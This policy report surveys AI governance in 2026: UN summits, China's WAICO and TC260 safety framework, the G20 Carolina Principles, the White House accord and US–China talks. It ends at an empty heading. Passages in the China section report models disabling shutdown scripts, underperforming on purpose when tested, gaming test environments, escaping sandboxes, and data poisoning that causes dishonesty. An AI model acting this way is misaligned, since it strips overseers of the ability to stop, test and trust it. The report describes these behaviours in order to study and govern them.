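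Officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 for a summit on responsible military AI. The organisers proposed a non-binding, 20-point declaration covering human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, and training for the people who use such systems. Only 35 countries signed, among them Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China declined, as Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reported.

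The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each government wants responsible use but fears falling behind less restrained rivals. Delegates also mentioned uncertainty about the future of the transatlantic alliance. Neither point fully explains why a government would refuse a non-binding text, and the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, also non-binding, in the same month. A more likely explanation is that the A Coruña text, unlike the New Delhi declaration, described what armies should do.

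In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made a bilateral statement on human control over military decisions, outside any UN body. Separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have moved slowly, and states extended them to 2028 shortly before the Bridgetown summit that month, according to an AP report cited in Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

Leaving out military AI was probably necessary to get every state to accept the panel and the Dialogue, but it is a serious limitation. A model that finds flaws in browsers is equally useful to an intelligence service, and the panel is allowed to study only civilian uses.

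### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At that year's General Assembly 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers again left out military uses and planned no negotiated text.

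At the close, Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to implement these measures (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

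Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had described the plan more modestly three days earlier: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He said countries would use the framework to build their own arrangements for AI safety. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because independent oversight of a frontier model requires access to it, and a framework that each country applies at home gives Barbados no access to a model in California or Hangzhou. Guterres may have been counting on the American and Chinese governments to provide that oversight, in which case other countries would still have to trust them.

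The replies were friendly, but few were commitments. Mottley wanted more than Guterres had proposed. She agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She thought this had to be a condition of sale. President Emmanuel Macron, speaking by video, argued that companies should have to accept safety principles before they could sell in a market. A government can impose either idea on its own territory without asking Washington or Beijing, which is an advantage over a UN text. But a small country has less leverage, because a company can decline to sell there.

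Norway and Finland had already gathered support from 32 states and the European Commission for a separate call to control frontier models. Berliner Zeitung reported that the UN had expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts in Bridgetown, but that a day after the summit there was no sign of a promise from either government. The newspaper also cited an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan recalled that both countries had failed to support earlier central safety initiatives.

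The summit's Call to Action focused on investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants suggested that countries in a region share pools of AI chips. Guterres has proposed a global fund for capacity-building and hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the hosts' final declaration named no donors.

### What universal membership is worth

The UN has moved slowly. Almost two years passed between the decision to create the panel and its preliminary report, and in that time the summits produced two declarations and completely changed their agenda twice. The Dialogue has not yet produced any commitments. By contrast, Britain took about two months of preparation to get ten countries and the EU to back a plan for testing frontier models at Bletchley.

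But that group moved quickly partly because it was small and like-minded, and it did not include China. The UN does include China, and the United States has kept attending despite its objections. Both countries have scientists on a panel that agreed in writing that nobody can guarantee control of advanced AI agents. These members speak only for themselves, but no summit text since Bletchley has recorded anything comparable with Chinese and American names attached.

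Universal membership helps most with harm that crosses borders, because the countries outside small meetings of AI powers are the least prepared for it. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to figures Gill cited before Bridgetown. Governments with nobody to act on a warning also need help responding, and the UN is well placed to organise both. But it would struggle to limit what a few American and Chinese companies build, because the other 191 members have no way of making those two countries' governments agree.

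Guterres's deadline looks optimistic, given that states took eleven months to agree on the terms for a panel that cannot make recommendations and a two-day meeting. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to try to meet it. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, when governments are supposed to negotiate their common understandings. The General Assembly will then review the Global Digital Compact during a session that opens in September 2027, and can decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.

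## China's programme and the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN's Global Dialogue closed in Geneva, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, with António Guterres present. WAICO's aims follow a programme that the Chinese government published in October 2023, less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

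### What China asks for

China's programme is its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Xi Jinping repeated most of it when he opened the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

China, which is not a member of the G7 or the OECD, wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. In 2023 it supported discussions at the UN about an international institution for this purpose.

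It also asserts that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The phrase "social system" matters to a one-party state, and is an objection to groups like the one behind the Seoul Declaration, whose members pledged to protect democratic values.

Respect for sovereignty means that companies supplying AI abroad should obey local law, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". Under this principle, a government would be within its rights to censor chatbots. Any government could also cite the principle to argue against foreign inspectors, so it is awkward to combine with strong verification.

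China has recently made specific offers on capacity-building. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) called AI "an international public good". A year later Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. A thousand places a year is modest for the whole developing world, but the governments that met in New Delhi had promised no quantities. A separate Chinese plan covers eight areas of cooperation, including data and access to computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

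Open-source models serve the same purpose. A country that has downloaded a model can run it without permission from an American company or the American government. The US government strengthened the case for open models in June 2026 by applying export controls to two of Anthropic's models, as Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reported. Open release also helps Chinese developers win users abroad.

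The Chinese government has called since 2023 for AI to remain under human control. President Xi Jinping added that countries should have laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to maintain that control. His proposals did not include a way for one country to verify whether another's systems were under control.

China also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. In 2026 Xi called for opposing "overstretching the national security concept", which Financial Express took as aimed mainly at American chip controls. Most of the programme would require little of the United States, but here China is asking it to abandon controls already in force.

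### From proposal to founding agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025. He warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" and urged delegates, many of them from developing countries, to join China in building more inclusive rules, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reported that Chinese officials called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and the new body a "useful supplement".

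This was a change from 2023, when China had wanted the UN itself to discuss an institution. Speed may partly explain the change. WAICO went from proposal to signing in less than a year, about as long as UN members had needed just to agree on terms for their panel and dialogue. Xi promoted the idea later in 2025 at the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit, and Tanner and colleagues noted that the United States skipped the leaders' portion. By June 2026 China was "accelerating" the work, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

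Guterres told the Shanghai conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July. The table uses the regional grouping from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

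| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
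| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Only four of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are on this list: Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya. No G7 member has signed, nor has India. Companies from six countries joined the Seoul commitments on frontier safety, and China is the only one of the six in WAICO. The organisation's decisions about frontier models will therefore apply to hardly any developers outside China.

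The members are not necessarily siding with China against the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, three weeks before it signed in Shanghai. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then praised China's leadership at the conference. Joining both groups is a sensible way for a country with no frontier lab to get chips from the American side and training from the Chinese side.

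### What the agreement says about safety and enforcement

The founders describe WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has gone through the agreement article by article. He lists six functions, all limited to civilian AI:

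- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them
- cooperating on capacity-building
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice
- cooperating on science and encouraging an open-source ecosystem
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

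Safety is one of the purposes in Article 2, where members undertake to address AI risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". But none of the six functions involves testing a frontier model, warning other members of an accident or checking that a government has kept a promise. SESEC's summary of WAICO's work priorities also emphasises capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN.

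The agreement creates only two organs, a Council of all the members that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Magliveras describes no inspectorate or penalties. The only duty he spells out for members is paying annual contributions, which the Council will set using the Universal Postal Union's scale. WAICO can also accept money from outside governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. A member can leave with a year's notice.

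The Council needs two-thirds of its members present and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can carry a decision. If all 37 signatories ratify, 25 members would make a quorum and 17 votes could be enough. But WAICO can start work after only three ratifications, and two members would then make a quorum. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then carry a decision. This seems to require the other member to abstain, but he is right that WAICO could consist of only China and two partners until more countries ratify.

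Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually adopt legally binding rules on AI, which the UN could hardly ignore. WAICO's functions don't rule this out, but they don't strongly suggest it. SESEC raises the possibility that members might adopt Chinese-led standards in practice, which is a more likely route to influence. A ministry that buys a Chinese system, sends its staff on Chinese courses and gets advice from Shanghai may end up with Chinese technical standards without any vote in the Council.

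### Frontier risk at home

Chinese officials are much more specific about dangerous AI in documents meant for Chinese developers. The main one is the safety framework from TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity standards. TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

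The warnings about loss of control have grown more concrete with each version. The 2024 version did not rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself and sought power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which drew on Reuters. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control a governance principle. Many of China's leading technical organisations contributed to the 2025 version, along with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

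By 2026 the drafters were describing things that had already happened. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), they report that some models:

- kept working after users told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script
- recognised that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done
- exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, and broke out into real outside systems

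The drafters conclude that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control and interrupt a model, and on whether safety tests measure what they should. In the preface they warn that AI has begun to improve itself, and that humans may be unable to foresee or control how fast and in what direction it develops. The UN's scientific panel had reported much of this in July. A Chinese standards committee and American AI companies now describe the problem in similar terms, which they did not do when China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

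The framework is guidance, though. The committee asks developers to check safety during training, but the framework gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to observe those checks, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Since it regulated generative AI, the CAC has preferred yearly updates like this one to new binding laws, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

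China's binding AI rules apply mainly to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Such a company may have to pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator before launch. After launch, it must police content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also inspect its training data and algorithms, so the rules cover training too, but only because the company provides a public service.

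This leaves at least two gaps. The first is open models. Zhao pointed out that releasing a model's weights may not count as providing a service, and that the developer has little control over the copies people download. TC260's drafters acknowledge that users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy, even though the Chinese government recommends open models to other countries. The second gap is powerful models that companies use only internally, which have no public users but could still break out of a test environment.

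China has moved further on AI agents. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper actions, and calls for users to have the final say. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI said would be the world's first. An appendix to the new framework recommends giving each agent an identity and minimal permissions, requiring human approval for risky operations, and revoking the agent's credentials when it is retired. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews likened this to how an employee is treated.

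Chinese models pose these risks too. In August 2026 researchers said that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

### China's counterpart to a safety institute

China's nearest equivalent to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. Its Chinese name translates as "research network", which describes it better because it links existing institutions. One member is CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry that works on AI standards and evaluations.

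CnAISDA gives foreign researchers a point of contact in China. In July 2025 it hosted a session on AI safety in Shanghai attended by four Turing Award winners, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. CAICT and several partners released voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies at the session, according to ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The commitments expanded a December 2024 industry pledge to cover frontier risks and international cooperation. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice.

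Some of the technical work in China is substantial. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, described a CAICT report that treats "alignment resistance" in models as a frontier risk and expresses concern about AI developing self-awareness. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Chinese researchers tested models for cyberattack skills in 17 complex scenarios, and examined deception, self-replication and agents that change as they add to their own memory and tools. They found that contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the data was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated areas.

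But regulators, not CnAISDA, have the power to inspect companies. Chinese rules give no independent evaluator, including CnAISDA, a continuing role inside a lab. China is also still not a member of the international network of safety institutes. A foreign government can compare methods with CnAISDA's members, but it cannot rely on them to find out what an unreleased Chinese model can do.

### The objection to slowing down

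By September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other American AI executives were arguing that developers might have to slow frontier work if safeguards fell behind. On 14 September Reuters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about this argument and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman replied that threat narratives, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance.

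That answer avoided the question of whether slowing down would make AI safer. Amodei had made it easy to avoid by combining pacing with a ban on chip sales to China and other measures to preserve the American lead, a package Beijing was unlikely to welcome. Zhao likewise read the reply as an objection to the framing, and said China had taken no position on any particular way of pacing development.

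The next day Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesperson, gave a more conciliatory reply. He called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and said no single country or company could solve the problem alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He did not offer to slow AI development. Donald Trump had just dismissed the warnings and written "Whoever wins AI, wins!", so the White House would not have accepted a Chinese offer to pause.

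At home, too, TC260's drafters call promoting innovation the first priority, and since early 2026 the government has pushed companies to use AI in every industry. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. But those delays concerned services offered to the public, and do not show that Beijing would hold back the training of a more capable model.

### Concern about safety, or a bid for influence?

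The domestic record is fairly good evidence that China's concern about loss of control is sincere. Chinese experts wrote about it in 2024, two years before the current talks with Washington, and officials are now turning part of that concern into a mandatory standard. The new framework includes an English version, so its drafters clearly had foreign readers in mind. It came out shortly before Xi's visit to the United States, but this is weak evidence that it was timed for the visit, since TC260 had also published both earlier versions in September.

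Beijing's concern about AI risk could be sincere even if it is purely national. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, went further at a meeting in London in April 2026, though they were not speaking for their government. They joined Bengio and others in warning that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

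The argument that China seeks influence and relief from restrictions relies mostly on its diplomacy. China helped set up WAICO, whose functions include matching buyers with suppliers and coordinating standards, but not testing frontier models. It also had not joined the earlier summit texts on testing. Analysts interviewed by Reuters and cited by Financial Express saw WAICO as part of an effort to gain influence through cheap, open models and a coalition of developing countries.

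TC260's safety framework includes countries' use of export controls to cut off chips and software among the risks inherent in AI, alongside hallucination and data poisoning. OhmyNews noted that an appendix also lists respect for sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides as principles of trustworthy AI. A chip shortage can harm a country, but it is a trade grievance and has little in common with a model that disables its own shutdown script.

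The evidence suggests that both motives are present. Chinese officials appear to take frontier risk seriously as something for the Chinese state to manage, while they use international bodies mainly to gain partners and oppose American restrictions. They have shown no sign that they would accept a foreign check on a Chinese lab in return for the same access abroad. The mandatory standard for agents will at least show how far they are willing to bind their own companies, especially if it covers unreleased models.

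## The Carolina Principles and the American position at the G20

On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, adopted the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, an American proposal on how to regulate new technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios hosted the meeting. The principles are non-binding and go to the G20 leaders for formal adoption in December, at Donald Trump's golf club near Miami, according to *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. The United States had refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit, but China, Russia and the EU all accepted this American text. China did so twelve days before TC260 published its latest safety framework.

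### What the ministers adopted

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, a G20 document, contains 24 principles in three groups, which follow a technology from research through testing to everyday use. Most have little to do with safety. Governments aim to fund basic research, simplify grant paperwork and share what they learned from abandoned projects. They also favour regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a company is exempt from some of the usual rules.

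The advice on regulation is in the third group. Governments aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", so a medicines regulator might deal with AI in hospitals and a banking regulator with AI in lending. They aim to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". When weighing a rule, they should also consider the opportunity cost of delay, meaning the benefits people lose while a useful product waits for approval.

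This works well enough for a product with a single use, but a frontier model doesn't belong to any one sector. A medicines regulator can test a diagnostic tool, but it has no particular reason to examine a model that disables its own shutdown script. Such behaviour looks like a clear case of a novel consideration, so a government could cite the principles to support a new law on loss of control.

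The principles do not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "safety". The accompanying ministerial statement from the G20 (2026) does cover AI, mainly its use in public services, job training and copyright. It uses the word "safety" once, in a passage on comparing test data between trading partners. The ministers mentioned protecting people from risks but did not name misuse or loss of control.

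### Did the G20 reject new regulators?

Bloomberg reported that the document calls on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) gave a similar account. But neither the principles nor the ministerial statement contains such a clause.

The US government made the request. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that a White House official set out this position before the meeting. It is unclear whether the Americans proposed a clause and failed to get it adopted, or settled for softer wording from the start.

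The press reading has some basis, since the ministers prefer existing legal frameworks "where possible" and praise sectoral regulators' expertise and enforcement tools. A minister who wanted a new AI agency would have to explain why the existing ones could not do the job. But if the danger really was new, the minister could set up the agency without contradicting any of the 24 principles.

TechRepublic also described the principles as favouring rules on demonstrated harms over hypothetical risks, but that isn't in the text either. This description closely resembles advice that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave in Chapel Hill, where he told governments to regulate "practical and actual harm".

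The ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The UN's Global Dialogue easily fits that wording, but an international inspectorate would be much harder to reconcile with it.

### Why China, Russia and the EU could accept it

The qualifying phrases made the text easy to accept. "Where appropriate" appears four times in the principles, each of their three groups opens with "We aim to", and the ministers want governments to apply the whole document "in a flexible manner". In their statement, the ministers aim only to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the principles, so a government could read them and change nothing without breaking its word.

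China had called for respect for sovereignty since 2023, and it already regulates AI largely through its existing internet regulator. The ministers also supported voluntary capacity-building and "domestic technological capabilities", both long-standing Chinese interests. TechRepublic suggested that China and the United States, as rivals in openly released models, both benefit from keeping outside rules light. This is plausible, though neither government has given it as a reason.

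The passage China liked least was probably in the statement's section on supply chains, where the ministers seek to address "unnecessary market access barriers", including rules that force foreign companies to hand over technology. The United States has long complained about such rules in China, and the complaint has little to do with AI risk. The same sentence requires respect for "applicable legal frameworks", which gives China an easy defence.

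Accepting the text did not settle the wider dispute between China and the United States. Earlier that week, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster had accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control AI, and criticised Anthropic for withholding its most powerful models from China. Lutnick saw no reason to ease the chip restrictions.

Russia's reasons are harder to document, but the sovereignty clause would suit a government that has also signed the New Delhi declaration and the WAICO agreement.

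The EU had the most at stake because, as Stan pointed out, it had already adopted the kind of rules Washington was arguing against. Its AI Act was in force, and the act's transparency rules had applied since 2 August, as Tanner and colleagues noted. It was also enforcing the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, against ChatGPT. A law on the cybersecurity of digital products took effect that month.

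By September 2026, however, these laws were themselves existing legal frameworks. The ministers also endorsed respect for fundamental freedoms and "risk-based approaches", which the AI Act uses. The EU could therefore accept the principles without repealing any laws. American officials can still quote another principle, on updating rules that no longer fit the technology, when they press the EU to loosen its laws.

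Canada had signalled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The final principles include public trust.

### The American case

In support of the principles, Kratsios argued that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". Governments have dealt with new technologies before, and a regulator who starts from scratch may write a bad rule or hold up a good product. In Chapel Hill, Elon Musk said that AI could expand the world economy by 20 to 30 per cent.

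The administration also wants to stay ahead of China. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called AI a race in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. He said that to win it, the United States must make the best technology, secure its supply chains, and ensure that "American-led systems are the global default". An international regulator could slow American companies, and China might have a vote in it.

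Trump himself objects to international authority in general. In his address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he called proposals for global AI regulation a "globalist scheme", according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully* (2026). He also rejected global taxes and global government. At the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, Anews reported in *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

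By then Trump was calling the technology "SI", for superintelligence. He had told the UN that the word "artificial" made it sound fake, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). That name is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's argument that AI needs no special treatment, as is Trump's statement in Shenzhen that AI is the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution.

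### Risks that cross borders

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, raised the most serious objection after the Chapel Hill meeting. She pointed to recent attacks by rogue AI models and said that governments should prepare for such risks together. Good rules at home do not protect a country from models built elsewhere. If the measures abroad are voluntary, the country cannot insist on them and may not learn that they have failed.

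That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Banks in different countries depend on one another and often use the same software, so a purely national defence would leave gaps.

In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "bad elements" that needed very careful management. Judging by its policies, his administration wants each country to manage its own developers and intends to cooperate with partners it chooses. It also supports common technical standards. In February, the White House announced a project on secure standards for AI agents, and the Carolina Principles encourage international standards.

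This reply has some merit, because a government can act directly on developers based in its country. No international body could have imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models. But those controls shut out America's European allies and gave foreign governments no say in judging whether the models were safe.

In a smaller example on 3 December, American officials and AI companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA (2026). Much of the world relies on the same encryption, but other governments have little means of checking the assessment.

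### Pax Silica

Washington is also building a coalition around the supply of AI hardware through Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members call a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as building a group of trusted partners that can compete with China.

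After its June 2026 summit, the group had 24 members. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts the EU in addition to the 24, but the combined lists from Tanner and colleagues and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) contain 23 countries and the EU. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately. Kazakhstan was the only member that had also signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July.

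At the summit, 35 governments signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, saying they wanted an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Washington therefore had much of the support it wanted before the ministers met in Chapel Hill.

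The benefits members get in return are less clear. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together in July questioned what the group had to offer without a public roadmap. Many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models after the June export controls. Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results and noted that it left out Canada and Mexico.

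The State Department plans one project that does involve checking, a platform that records where chips and critical minerals come from and speeds their passage through ports, starting in Panama. Bean thinks its tracking data could also help enforce export controls. So the US government is more willing to build international systems for checking shipments than for checking what frontier models can do.

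On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which sets out a framework for protecting sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the partners as Britain, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important places in the chip industry, are not among the signatories. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips.

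Officials at the same retreat discussed five proposed working groups and what they could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). One would cover "superintelligence security and resilience". If it is set up, allies could use it to warn each other of AI incidents, but China would not be part of it.

### The accord with AI companies

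At home, Trump has relied on a one-page agreement. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the four layers of control that each company promised:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use
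- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent board committee that receives reports and ensures the company fixes problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The signatories accepted, however, that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

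Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

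The order is odd, because an auditor who starts on time may spend the first month without minimum standards to audit against. Still, outside audit goes beyond the Seoul commitments, which let companies judge themselves. The four layers do not include the Seoul promise to stop work on a model that remains too dangerous.

For other governments, the main limitation is that the audit reports go to the company's own board. A foreign ministry could learn that a company had hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found. The accord also doesn't cover any Chinese developers.

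A further report may influence whether any of this becomes law. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027, just after the companies' second deadline.

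## The US–China talks of 2024–2026

The American and Chinese governments have rarely met to talk about AI. Their first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, did not lead to continuing talks. They resumed talks in 2026 alongside their trade negotiations, and in September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts to Geneva, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Americans wanted to discuss AI risks and how to counter them, especially in military uses, but the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

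Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a less favorable account of the American team, describing it as generalists from diplomatic and White House channels. The Chinese team came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not its arms control department. Both accounts describe the Chinese team as diplomats, for whom American trade restrictions would have been a natural subject. The channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

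In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each side already favoured the policy for its own reasons, and that officials negotiated only when and how to announce it. The statement therefore required no concessions from either country, and neither could check whether the other was complying. But both presidents had affirmed the same specific sentence, and Asia Society, writing before the 2026 talks began, still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

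### Beijing, May 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander credit Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 with reviving the talks. Access to Mythos grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. The Chinese government now had to worry about a model it could not examine, and the US government had to expect a Chinese equivalent.

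Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing on 14 May. That day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and promised a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Five days later the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to launch "an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported.

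The White House fact sheet dealt mainly with economic ties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Asia Society noted that China had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States had not issued a matching statement. For the next four months, the American commitment consisted largely of Bessent's television remarks.

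### The distillation accusations

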